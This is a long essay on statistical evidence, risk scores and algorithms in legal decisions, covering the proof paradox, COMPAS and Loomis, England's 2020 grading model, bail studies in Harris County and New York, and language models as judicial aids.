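Another proposal avoids the problem of honest mistakes. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith proposes that a court should find against someone only if a mistake would call for an explanation. The test depends on what is normal instead of what is frequent. If a witness wrongly says that a bus was blue, something must explain the mistake, such as poor light or a lie. But if one bus in ten in a town is red and a red bus caused the accident, nothing needs explaining. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof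 paradox*, reports that this test seems to rule out convictions on DNA evidence alone, because unrelated people occasionally match by chance. Critics worry that it would exclude fingerprints too.

### Why the law should care

Enoch and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own account and others like it. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. In system A, courts convict only when they know that the defendant is guilty. In system B, courts sometimes convict without knowing this, but they convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues consider it a fetish to choose A, because that means accepting a greater risk of wrongful conviction for the sake of a philosophical property of the verdicts.

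They therefore defend the law's caution on practical grounds. Suppose that 98 per cent of the people at a stadium have climbed the fence, and John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether he pays or not, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to pay. He would have a reason if courts relied on footage from a camera on the fence, because the footage depends on what he does.

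The size of this effect is uncertain. Chiao points out that many people know little about how courts use evidence, and that most people refrain from assault for moral reasons as well as from fear of punishment. Ross adds that a bus company could protect itself by tracking its vehicles. Enoch and colleagues accept that where the incentive argument does not apply, courts have no practical reason to distrust a statistic more than an equally reliable witness.

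Their argument does suggest sorting the facts in a risk score by whether counting them gives people a reason to act differently. Defendants who know that missed court dates count against them have a reason to attend, but counting the fact that someone is under 23 gives nobody a reason to change what they do.

### Verdicts that rest on statistics

Ross (2019), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, argues that some verdicts based on statistics alone are appropriate, given the wider aims of legal systems. A court has to either hold a defendant responsible or let them go, while someone who hears that a neighbour probably stole a television can go on believing only that the neighbour probably did it. Ross concludes that the standards for what a person should believe do not settle what a court should do.

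Some courts already use statistics about groups to decide individual cases. British courts have held employers responsible for asbestos-related disease on statistical evidence of the risk, even though a victim who worked for several employers often cannot show whose asbestos caused the illness. Some American courts have divided liability for a cancer-causing drug among its manufacturers by market share, because the victims could not tell whose pills had harmed them. Without statistics, those victims would have had no chance of compensation.

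*Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (Ross, 2020) adds evidence to the bus example. The Blue Bus Company runs 75 per cent of the buses and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. The bus left marks that only one brand of tyre makes, and 90 per cent of blue buses have that brand, compared with only 5 per cent of red ones. It also lost a hubcap of a type found on 96 per cent of blue buses and 2 per cent of red ones.

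The market shares make a blue bus 3 times as likely as a red one. If tyres and hubcaps vary independently within each fleet, the tyre marks multiply those odds by 90/5, or 18, to 54 to 1. The hubcap multiplies them by 96/2, or 48, to 2,592 to 1. The probability that the bus was blue is then above 99.9 per cent. Ross finds it hard to accept that the pedestrian should still lose because all the evidence is statistical.

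The tyre marks and the hubcap differ from a bare statistic like the market share because they came from the bus that caused the accident, but a court can still interpret them only by knowing how common each brand is in each fleet. DNA evidence also depends on facts about other people. An expert can say only how rarely an unrelated person would match, and if that figure is one in ten million, about six people in a country of 60 million would match by chance. The bus example therefore weakens the case for a blanket rule against statistics, though it does not show that a single base rate is ever enough to justify a decision.

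### Statistical bail and judge bail

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that all evidence depends on generalisations. A court trusts an eyewitness because people can usually recognise, remember and report what they see. Chiao develops the point with two bail hearings.

In what Chiao calls statistical bail, an algorithm weighs the arrested person's age, sex and alleged crime, and a judge follows its recommendation to detain. In judge bail, a judge orders detention after considering the same three facts along with the person's manner in court, criminal record, unstable employment and drug problems. This judge is also relying on beliefs about how people with drug problems or unstable jobs tend to behave, although the hearing seems more individual. Chiao thinks the most obvious difference is that researchers have tested the algorithm's generalisations, while the judge's come from personal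 experience.

He is right that both judges generalise, but the comparison leaves out a judge who asks why the defendant missed court, as a magistrate might ask the 23-year-old. The belief that prisoners cannot attend hearings elsewhere is also a generalisation, but it has hardly any exceptions. Some generalisations are much more reliable than others, and a judge who asks questions may find a better one.

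Bail also differs from the prison yard case in what the court has to establish. To convict, the court must find that Jones attacked the guard. At a bail hearing, as Chiao notes, the court must decide whether the defendant poses a high enough risk, which is a question about probability. A statistic can be direct evidence of that risk, so the proof paradox is much less of a problem for bail than for a conviction.

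### Chiao's argument for accuracy

Chiao starts from the claim that courts always have a reason to prefer accurate verdicts, although other values may outweigh that reason. He then examines what he calls the Powerful Intuition, that proving something about many people who resemble you falls far short of proving it about you. He asks whether any argument can turn this intuition into a general objection to algorithms in court.

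Chiao answers the sensitivity account by looking at many cases together. A court that convicted all 100 prisoners would make one mistake, and a court that acquitted them all would make 99. Under the threshold formula for bail, convicting does less expected harm unless a wrongful conviction is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Chiao does not say what the ratio should be, but he agrees that the decision depends on it.

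Chiao suspects that people object to convicting Jones partly because the court would be making no effort to find the innocent prisoner. Whether the evidence separates guilty from innocent depends on who the suspects are. If the whole town were under suspicion, including 9,900 people outside the yard, checking who was in the yard would pick out all 99 attackers and clear all but one of the 9,901 innocent people. Chiao concedes that evidence does not become acceptable merely because it clears people nobody suspected. If the court already knows that every attacker was in the yard, presence there does not help it identify the innocent prisoner. Risk scores do somewhat better because they distinguish between defendants, although only moderately well.

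A further argument appeals to the rule of law. The state may lawfully punish Jones only if he attacked the guard. A court that relies on the 99 per cent figure has checked that the state could lawfully punish most people in his position, but not whether it may lawfully punish Jones.

Chiao gives three replies. Every legal system makes mistakes, so none can treat avoiding a wrongful conviction as infinitely more important than convicting the guilty. The rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which means comparing each case with others on a limited number of features. And courts may not be the only way to check the state. Chiao thinks that if speed cameras became reliable enough, their accuracy could protect drivers from arbitrary fines just as well as a hearing.

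A demand for individualised evidence can also protect the state instead of the defendant. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on Georgia's death row presented statistics showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death there than killers of Black victims. The US Supreme Court accepted the figures for the sake of argument but ruled against him, five votes to four, because he had not shown that any official had discriminated in his own case.

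Chiao concludes that the main arguments built on the intuition do not justify rejecting algorithms altogether. He does not claim to have refuted the intuition itself, nor does he argue for replacing judges. He accepts that a fair hearing may sometimes matter more than a gain in accuracy, and that it is not necessarily unreasonable to give strict priority to checking each use of state power. He considers it too early to say whether other institutions can do this checking as well as courts. His argument supports a particular score only if using it makes decisions more accurate.

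### Shonubi's earlier trips

American judges faced a real version of the blue bus problem in *United States v. Shonubi*. In 1991 officers at JFK airport in New York caught Charles Shonubi with 427.4 grams of heroin, which he had swallowed in balloons. The trial court found that he had made eight smuggling trips, and the federal sentencing guidelines required it to count the drugs from all of them. So the court multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced him to 151 months in prison.

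The appeals court sent the case back because there was no specific evidence of how much Shonubi had carried on his earlier trips. The prosecution then produced data on 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at the same airport. According to one analysis, there was a 99 per cent chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090 grams on his seven earlier trips. The trial court again sentenced him to 151 months in prison.

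In 1997 the appeals court rejected that sentence too. According to Jorgensen, Judge Newman wrote that the analyses concerned drug trafficking generally, not Shonubi. The trial court finally counted only the 427.4 grams and reduced the sentence to 97 months.

The ruling leaves zero as the estimate of how much heroin Shonubi carried on earlier trips. If he made seven earlier smuggling trips, he almost certainly carried some, so zero is a worse estimate than the one the court rejected. But the prosecution's figure depended on comparing him with Nigerian couriers at JFK. Chiao mentions other comparison groups, such as couriers who also worked as toll collectors, which might have given different amounts. He thinks courts face the same choice whenever they compare a case with earlier ones, so having to choose a group is not a reason to rule out statistics. The 23-year-old's score also involves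 this choice, because a county could compare the defendant with everyone who has two missed dates, or only with people who missed one of them because they were in jail.

### The right to be treated as an individual

A defendant might accept that a prediction is good evidence and still say it is unfair to suffer because of it. Lawyers often express this objection as a right to be treated as an individual, but they disagree about what the right protects.

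Jorgensen argues that the right to be treated as an individual is not a right to personalised treatment, partly because a score with many variables can be highly personalised. She cites the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who points out that personalisation can leave people worse off. It can also conflict with applying the law equally and sharing burdens fairly. A score that took account of the defendant's neighbourhood, friends and childhood would be more personal than the PSA, but few defendants would prefer it.

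Other philosophers base the right on respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to choose how to act. Ronald Dworkin argued that it is unjust to detain someone because of an actuarial prediction, however accurate. Antony Duff argued that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. People still choose how to act, even when belonging to a group with a high crime rate is part of the background to their choices.

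The presumption that people obey the law explains why a search or detention based on a group's crime rate seems insulting. But, as Jorgensen observes, it does not explain what is wrong with using scores at sentencing, because a conviction has already defeated the presumption.

Jorgensen also argues that before deliberately harming someone, a decision-maker should have confidence that would survive most new information, and that statistics alone cannot provide this. The estimate for the 23-year-old, for example, drops below the threshold as soon as the county learns about the time in custody.

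Her own view is that the right is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. Other people's crimes do not weaken a person's claim against extra suspicion or punishment, even if that person resembles them. She allows predictions in criminal law under three conditions:

- People must be able to control the facts that count against them.
- The state must disclose which facts it uses, clearly enough for people to avoid them and criticise the choice.
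- If a prediction imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, those same people must receive benefits that outweigh the burdens.

Under these conditions, a bail score could not count the defendant's age. It could count missed court dates, except any missed because the defendant was in jail. Some officials worry that people will manipulate a published score. Jorgensen replies that this does no harm if changing the predictor also changes the outcome, as when defendants avoid points for missed dates by coming to court.

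She thinks few current tools would pass. Income, education, neighbourhood and previous contact with the police often reflect disadvantage, and she doubts that a score without such facts would predict well enough to justify using it. She therefore rejects most current uses of these tools for bail and street crime. She is more open to predicting financial crime, where one offender can have many victims and extra scrutiny usually falls on people who can bear it.

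Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), argues that these conditions are too weak. Sabera defends negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only guilty people and never more than they deserve. On this view, lengthening a sentence because of a predicted crime punishes someone for an act they have not committed and may decide not to commit. Sabera also doubts that people fully control even the facts that Jorgensen would allow. People can choose their friends, for example, but those who grew up in a high-crime area are more likely to have friends with arrest records.

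An obvious difficulty for this view is that many countries detain people they consider dangerous. Sabera accepts detention in rare cases, where a person's own actions show a grave danger, and describes posing such a danger as a form of desert, which is much broader than the word's usual meaning. The theory also offers little guidance on detention to ensure that a defendant comes to court, since this is not supposed to be punishment at all.

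These theories concern criminal law, so the entries for welfare in the table extend their reasoning.

| Use of a prediction | Respect for autonomy (Dworkin, Duff) | Jorgensen | Sabera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Not without suspicious conduct by the person | Only with disclosed, avoidable predictors; most promising for financial crime | No |
| Detention before trial | No | Rarely, and not with most current scores | Only if the person's own actions show grave danger |
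| Longer sentence | The presumption of harmlessness no longer rules it out | Only under the three conditions | No |
| Parole | Same as for sentencing | Only under the three conditions | No prediction about the individual |
| Welfare | Offers of help are acceptable; treating a claimant as a suspected cheat is not | Offers of help are easiest to justify; fraud checks need the three conditions | Data may guide general policy, such as reducing poverty |

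Chiao's position would require comparing the gain in accuracy from each of these uses with whatever else the decision put at risk, rather than forbidding any of them in advance.

### Loomis and the COMPAS score

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A COMPAS report gave him a high score for each type of risk it measured. The judge mentioned the report when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

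Loomis argued that the COMPAS report violated his right to due process. He objected that he could not check its accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that it described groups instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had other reasons for it. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as one factor among several, but said the score must not be the deciding factor or be used to decide whether to send someone to prison or how severe the sentence should be. It also required reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rely on group data, that no validation study for Wisconsin had been completed, and that research suggests the score may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

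The Wisconsin court accepted that a decision based mainly on a group score would raise a constitutional problem, but it thought that other evidence could make the sentence individual. That is reasonable if the score has little effect, but the score's purpose is less clear under these limits. The court suggested using it to find low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison, but that is also a decision about whether to send someone to prison. Jorgensen's disclosure condition would exclude the score while its method remains secret, and Sabera would exclude it even if the company published everything.

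### England's school grades in 2020

A similar dispute arose outside criminal law when the Covid-19 pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected the predictions to be too generous overall, so it used a statistical model to adjust them.

For a large class, the model started with the grades the school's pupils had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted these for differences in the year groups' earlier exam results, then assigned the grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. The teachers' predicted grades had no effect in these classes. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted. This tended to help private schools, which often have small classes.

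On 13 August, Ofqual published the results for A-levels, the exams that most applicants to English universities take. About 39 per cent of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade.

The model did use one piece of individualised evidence, the pupil's rank. But suppose a school's best pupils in a subject had received a B in each of the last three years, and this year's best pupil deserved an A*. The model would probably have given that pupil a B, and the grade would have been the same if the pupil had been only slightly better than the rest of the class. The pupil also had no control over how earlier pupils did. By both the sensitivity test and Jorgensen's control condition, this was a poor way to grade that pupil.

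The argument for the model was that it kept grades comparable between years. In 2019, about 25 per cent of A-level grades in England were A or A*. The model would have raised this to about 28 per cent, but in the final results it was about 38 per cent. This put applicants from other years at a disadvantage when they competed with these pupils for university places. Pupils with cautious teachers also did worse than equally good pupils with generous ones.

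## Facts missing from the record, and how well judges use them

Ofqual's model gave an exceptional pupil the same grade as a good one because it could not take into account the fact that set the pupil apart. A teacher or magistrate can notice such a fact. But people at a hearing also notice many things that only seem important, and researchers have spent decades testing how well judges distinguish these from the facts that matter.

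### The broken-leg problem

The broken-leg problem is that a rare fact should sometimes overturn a statistical forecast that is usually good. The name comes from Meehl's example of a professor who cannot go to the cinema because he has broken his leg.

Such a fact is missing from the formula because it is rare. To estimate a weight for it, developers would need many past cases that included it, and too few professors break a leg to supply them. Developers can write exceptions, but only for facts they foresee. Each unforeseen fact is uncommon, but there are so many kinds that a busy magistrate could easily meet one every day.

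In the invented county, ignoring the absence explained by the custody lowers the 23-year-old's score from 6 points to 4 and the estimated risk from 35 to 22 per cent, which is low enough for release. But the custody is less decisive than a broken leg, because a leg in plaster makes the trip to the cinema nearly impossible, while the custody only removes one piece of evidence that the defendant is unreliable. The 22 per cent figure is also based on other people with 4 points, few of whom will have spent time in another county's jail. If an arrest elsewhere is itself a sign of risk, the defendant's true risk is higher.

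A magistrate who listens to excuses will sometimes believe a false one. Suppose that 100 defendants have 6 points, and that ten of them have a genuine excuse and a 22 per cent chance of missing court. For the whole group to average 35 per cent, the other 90 must miss court about 36 per cent of the time. As before, a needless detention costs 1 and a missed hearing costs 2. Releasing someone with risk p instead of detaining them changes the expected cost by

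2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

This is −0.34 (a saving) for a person with a genuine excuse and about +0.09 (a small loss) for a person with a false one. The magistrate could believe three false excuses for every true one and still do better than a court that always followed the score.

The result changes if the people with false excuses are more dangerous to release. If their risk is 60 per cent, each false excuse adds 0.8 to the total loss, which is more than two true ones take off it. Meehl's check on how often experts are right is therefore not enough, because the amount of harm that follows when they are wrong also matters.

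### Useful facts and noise

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, a judge and a model both have the recorded facts (X), such as age and earlier charges, but only the judge has the unrecorded ones (U), such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also exposed to noise (ε), meaning irrelevant or barely relevant influences such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The machine's prediction is therefore f(X), and the human's is g(X, U, ε).

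The custody in the other county belongs to U if nobody has entered it in the local record. If the magistrate is also annoyed because the defendant slouches, that belongs to ε, the noise. Knowing about the custody improves her forecast and the annoyance makes it worse, so her forecast may be better or worse than the score. Even without noise, she may go wrong because f and g combine the facts differently. She might give the current charge too much weight and the missed dates too little.

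It's often hard to say in advance whether an observation is a useful fact or noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat remorse as useful and demeanour as noise, but a magistrate judges remorse largely from demeanour. Only a comparison with what defendants later do could show whether her impression helps.

### Bail hearings in Harris County

Manchanda and colleagues looked for signs of unrecorded facts in 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, which 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025. The cases involved the county's more serious misdemeanours, such as family violence, repeated drink-driving and new charges against people already awaiting trial. The county releases most other people accused of misdemeanours without a hearing, under a court-approved settlement of 2019. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the cases studied.

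The researchers tried to predict each magistrate's rulings with decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and has more than one earlier warrant, that ends in a prediction. Each prediction used at most five questions. Several trees may fit the same magistrate's rulings about equally well, so the researchers collected all the trees that came close to the best one, which gave them between 7 and 1,188 for each magistrate. They called a ruling unexplainable if every one of that magistrate's trees predicted it wrongly.

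About 18 per cent of the rulings were unexplainable, ranging from 2 to 33 per cent for individual magistrates. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the unexplainable rulings. Every one involved a mistake on the form, information about charges or custody outside the county, or some detail missing from the database.

On one form, which closely matches the bail example, the magistrate granted a personal bond and wrote that the defendant reported being in custody elsewhere on the missed court date and knew when to come back. The database showed only the absence. Two other cases involved the same class of family assault. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The first got a personal bond and the second did not, although the recorded facts were similar. In a third type of case, someone had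 ticked the boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond, so the database showed the wrong result.

This is good evidence that magistrates hear relevant facts that the database lacks, but weaker evidence that those facts explain the rulings. Almost any case file contains a detail that is missing from a database, and the researchers do not report reading rulings that the trees predicted correctly for comparison. The magistrates also wrote the reasons themselves, and one who ruled out of dislike for the defendant could usually find an acceptable reason to write down.

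After the researchers set aside the rulings that no good tree could predict, a single small tree matched at least 85 per cent of the rest for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Part of this apparent order comes from removing those rulings first.

The trees also differed greatly between magistrates, although age was important for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful facts for predicting the rulings of 12 magistrates. This does not prove that those magistrates considered race, because race can be associated with other facts that they did consider. For two of the magistrates, the trees gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of the cases with defendants aged 24 or under, a group that would include the 23-year-old. This figure compares models of the two magistrates rather than their rulings, because they did not rule on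 the same defendants.

The researchers compared actual rulings by matching a case with a similar one that the same magistrate had decided and another that a different magistrate had decided. A magistrate gave the same ruling in similar cases 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time.

Manchanda and colleagues describe 55 per cent agreement between magistrates as close to random guessing, which would be right if magistrates granted and refused bonds equally often. But two magistrates who each refused 82.5 per cent of defendants at random would agree in 0.825² + 0.175² of cases, or about 71 per cent. By this measure, a magistrate agrees with her own earlier rulings only slightly more often than she would by chance. Agreement between magistrates is below chance, which could happen if some refuse far more often than others or if the matched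 cases are not typical of the whole.

The gap between 76 and 55 is more informative than either number, because both come from the same sets of matched cases. Part of the gap may still reflect differences between the cases, because the magistrates did not see quite the same mix of defendants. A program guessing the magistrate from the facts of a case was right about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

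The study has no data on who later came to court, so it cannot show whether the lenient or the strict magistrates forecast better, or whether the unexplainable rulings were wiser than the others. But whichever magistrate is right, a defendant can reasonably complain if their freedom depends on who is on duty that day.

### What else affects a judge's decision

Experiments suggest several ways noise can enter a ruling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list studies in which judges or jurors neglected base rates, thought an event had been more foreseeable once they knew it had happened, or treated people from other groups differently. Other studies found anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen even when it is irrelevant. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which the number on a pair of rigged dice affected the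 sentences people proposed for the same crime.

These experiments usually present a short written case and change one detail. They can show that the detail matters, but not how much it would matter in a courtroom, where the judge weighs it alongside many other facts.

In one early study, judges said they weighed many facts when setting bail, but they seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a British experiment on bail, a rule of thumb that used only two facts best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A magistrate who works like this may hear about the custody and still not use it. In asylum cases, which courts often assign to judges at random, some judges grant far more claims than others. Judges also seem less likely to grant a claim just after granting another, as if they found two good claims in a row suspicious.

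A well-known study of Israeli parole boards found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent after a meal break to nearly zero just before the next one. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last before a break. If so, weaker cases may explain much of the decline.

Experience may do little to correct these habits, because a judge never learns whether a person she jailed would have come to court. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to predict reoffending in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Participants did about as well as algorithms on one set of cases, as an earlier experiment had found, but the algorithms were more accurate on three others. The gap was especially large when participants were not told immediately whether each prediction was correct. Algorithms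 also did better when people had more facts to work with. The participants were not judges and were given only recorded facts, so the experiment cannot show what a judge gains from asking a question.

### New York's judges against an algorithm

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the founding comparison of bail judges with machine learning in 2018. They trained a model on cases that New York City judges heard between 2008 and 2013, mainly to predict which defendants would miss court.

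Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone because of an unrecorded warning sign, such as a remark about leaving the state. The jailed defendants would then be riskier than released people with the same record, and assuming that both groups would behave alike would make the judge look worse than she was.

The researchers avoided much of this problem because chance largely determined which judge heard a case. On average, lenient and strict judges in the same courtroom and shift therefore saw similar defendants, including in ways no database recorded.

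Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. They can let the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of them and treat those ten as jailed, which leaves 80. If fewer people in this group missed court than in the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge, and the researchers did not have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. The method does not work for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions for them.

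According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the stricter judges jailed extra people from every level of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest defendants. Judges also released some very high-risk defendants nearly as often as people with a much lower risk. In the simulations, following the algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures. Racial disparities in jailing also fell.

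The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The charge is probably the first thing a judge reads, and the judges seem to have let it outweigh a long history of missed court dates.

The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges, by predicting their rulings instead of the defendants' behaviour. Decisions based on this model led to fewer failures than the judges' own decisions. The model used only recorded facts, so it left out anything useful the judges had learned in the courtroom, along with the effects of their moods and distractions. Since it did better overall, the moods and distractions apparently did more harm than the unrecorded facts did good. Some of those facts may still have been valuable, and a judge who used only the valuable ones would have done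 better than the model that imitated her.

These gains are simulated, and they assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, which real judges do not. They also come from Kleinberg's model, which researchers built for the study, so a court cannot assume that the score it has bought would perform as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later comparison in which the PSA's recommendations produced more errors and more false positives for reoffending than judges did on their own.

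### Mistakes or different values

A judge can depart from an algorithm without making a bad forecast. She may consider it worse to jail a teenager than an adult, or she may have information that the algorithm lacks. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies a test that Rambachan designed to allow for both possibilities. It uses the same New York data and concentrates on the 25 judges with the most cases, who decided 243,118 in total.

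A judge fails the test only if her rulings would be inconsistent with accurate forecasts however she weighed the two kinds of mistake and whatever private information she had.

Suppose that a judge has one threshold for the risk of missing court, which she applies to all defendants of the same race and age group. On average, the people she releases should have a risk below it, and the people she jails a risk above it. Now suppose that 40 per cent of the people she released from the riskiest tenth missed court, while the records of more lenient judges show that at most 25 per cent of the people she jailed from the safest tenth would have done so. Her threshold would have to be at least 40 per cent and at most 25 per cent, which is impossible. Her knowledge of facts missing from the record cannot explain this, because if she had used it well, the people she released would have been less likely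 to miss court than the people she jailed.

At least 20 per cent of the 25 judges failed the test, and the share rose to 32 per cent under one of the assumptions about which defendants a judge might want to favour. The judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating safe and risky defendants as more alike than they were. Their clearest mistakes all concerned the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed in the middle of the range. A model with ordinary accuracy for a risk score (an AUC of 0.69) was enough to expose these mistakes.

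The test still depends on an assumption about what judges value. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail parents of small children, and these parents miss court more often because they cannot find childcare. She might fail the test even though she forecasts their behaviour correctly and has decided to accept the risk. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several assumptions and got similar results, but they could not rule this out because the records contain no family details.

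They also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The rule did better for most of the values they tried for the harm of a needless detention, but over one range it made no improvement or made things worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Rambachan simulated replacing all the judges, the result depended more heavily on such assumptions. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

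The evidence therefore supports giving judges statistical help with cases at the extremes more than it supports replacing judges entirely. A judge who looks mainly at the charge can get a case wrong even when the record makes it easy. This is slightly surprising, since one might expect judges to struggle mainly with close cases.

Random assignment has also helped researchers study race. New York's judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, which could reflect a difference in risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the differences between judges to estimate the risk of misconduct in each group, including among people who stayed in jail. It attributes two thirds of the gap to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and finds evidence that racial bias contributed. Even a statistical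 rule that leaves out race would not automatically remove the problem, since age and criminal history can be associated with race.

Some judges use extra facts well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than an algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely than others to release people whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups had more information than the algorithm, but they differed in which parts of it they used.

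### What a language model can read

The better judges in that study found useful facts in written case reports, which a language model can also read. So which facts count as recorded depends partly on the technology. A 2026 language model could detect from the Harris County forms that someone had ticked two incompatible boxes, or that one assault was much worse than another.

Reading more of the file also exposes a model to more irrelevant detail. Liu tested five models from 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on short invented cases. Each case came in versions that differed in one detail, and Liu aimed for ten usable answers to each version.

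In a discrimination case, the models awarded employees between about 1.6 and 3.1 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company. People award about three times as much, so most of the models were somewhat less biased. Having an expert witness from Yale instead of Ohio State also affected the models less than it affects people. But the models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale just because a classmate had broken her tablet computer, compared with an increase of 0.5 points in people.

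The answers also varied from run to run. One model's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A court that switched from a risk score to a language model might therefore lose the consistency that made a machine attractive. Averaging many runs would reduce the variation but would not remove a bias they all shared.

The models in Liu's study are more than a year behind the best current ones, and the cases were a few paragraphs long. The results show that a language model can have its own kind of noise, but they provide little evidence about whether it would find the one decisive sentence in a file of several hundred pages.

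However well a model reads, it can use only the facts it is given. The Harris County magistrate wrote the earlier custody on the form because the defendant had talked about it. A model reading the file on the morning of the hearing might have found only the missed date. A court could fill some of these gaps by letting a model question defendants or by connecting it to other counties' jail records, but that would work only if the defendant answered and the other county kept proper records.

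Some facts remain unconfirmed after everyone has asked. Suppose the 23-year-old gave a false name when arrested in the other county. A clerk there finds no matching entry, and the defence lawyer has only the defendant's word. Reading more records cannot settle whether the story is true. The magistrate is no better than anyone else at detecting lies, and demeanour is a poor guide. She can postpone her ruling while somebody compares fingerprints, or she can decide to believe the defendant and take responsibility if the story turns out to be false.

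## Applying legal rules whose words do not settle the case

Suppose the fingerprints match, and everyone agrees that the 23-year-old was in another county's jail on one of the missed dates. The magistrate may still have to decide whether a statute that penalises anyone who "fails to appear" covers a prisoner whose jailers did not bring them to court, and no record can answer that question.

### Open texture and equity

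The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture". Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. People who banned vehicles in 1960, for example, did not choose between a quiet park and the convenience of electric scooter riders. Somebody has to make that choice now, and Hart thought that a judge who makes it is partly making law.

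Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that because laws have to be general, a generally good law sometimes gives the wrong result. Equity, in his sense, means correcting the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have decided if present. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, it covers ambulances on any ordinary reading. But a judge who fined an ambulance driver for going in to help someone who had collapsed would defeat the rule's purpose by following its words.

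The rule's wording does not settle the scooter case, so whoever decides it must add something to the words. The wording does settle the ambulance case, but wrongly, and the decider has to notice the error. The 23-year-old's case could be either type. One magistrate might read "fails" as implying that the person had a choice, while another might accept that the statute covers the absence but refuse to impose the penalty.

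Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, explain why all general rules have this problem. A rule applies to some cases that fall outside its purpose and leaves out others that fall within it, so applying it is always slightly arbitrary. Letting officials make exceptions reduces the arbitrariness, but a park keeper with the power to exempt ambulances from a rule could also use it to exempt friends.

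### Forecasting a ruling and making one

Developers can train a program to score risk using records of whether released defendants came back to court, but they cannot use outcomes to train one to decide whether a scooter was a vehicle, because no later event will show the answer.

A machine could learn to predict what judges would decide. The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie proposed this for disputes over whether a worker, such as an Uber driver, is an employee or an independent contractor. He wrote that machine learning could predict the Tax Court of Canada's classifications with more than 98 per cent confidence. Endicott and Yeung, who discuss his proposal, assume for the sake of argument that the predictions are very reliable, and they see them as useful legal advice. But they argue that if the state made a prediction binding, it would be enforcing a pattern in earlier decisions without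 anyone having adjudicated the driver's dispute.

The tribunal's new rulings show whether the program still predicts them correctly, but there would be no new rulings if the program replaced the tribunal. If a company then invented a new way of hiring drivers, the program would classify its drivers by their resemblance to drivers under the old contracts.

Some judges have used language models for the narrower task of finding out what ordinary people mean by a word. Kieffaber (2026) describes Judge Kevin Newsom's 2024 opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* as the first in which a federal judge openly proposed this. The dispute was over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. According to the University of Chicago, the judge found the model's answer helpful, although the outcome of the case did not depend on that question.

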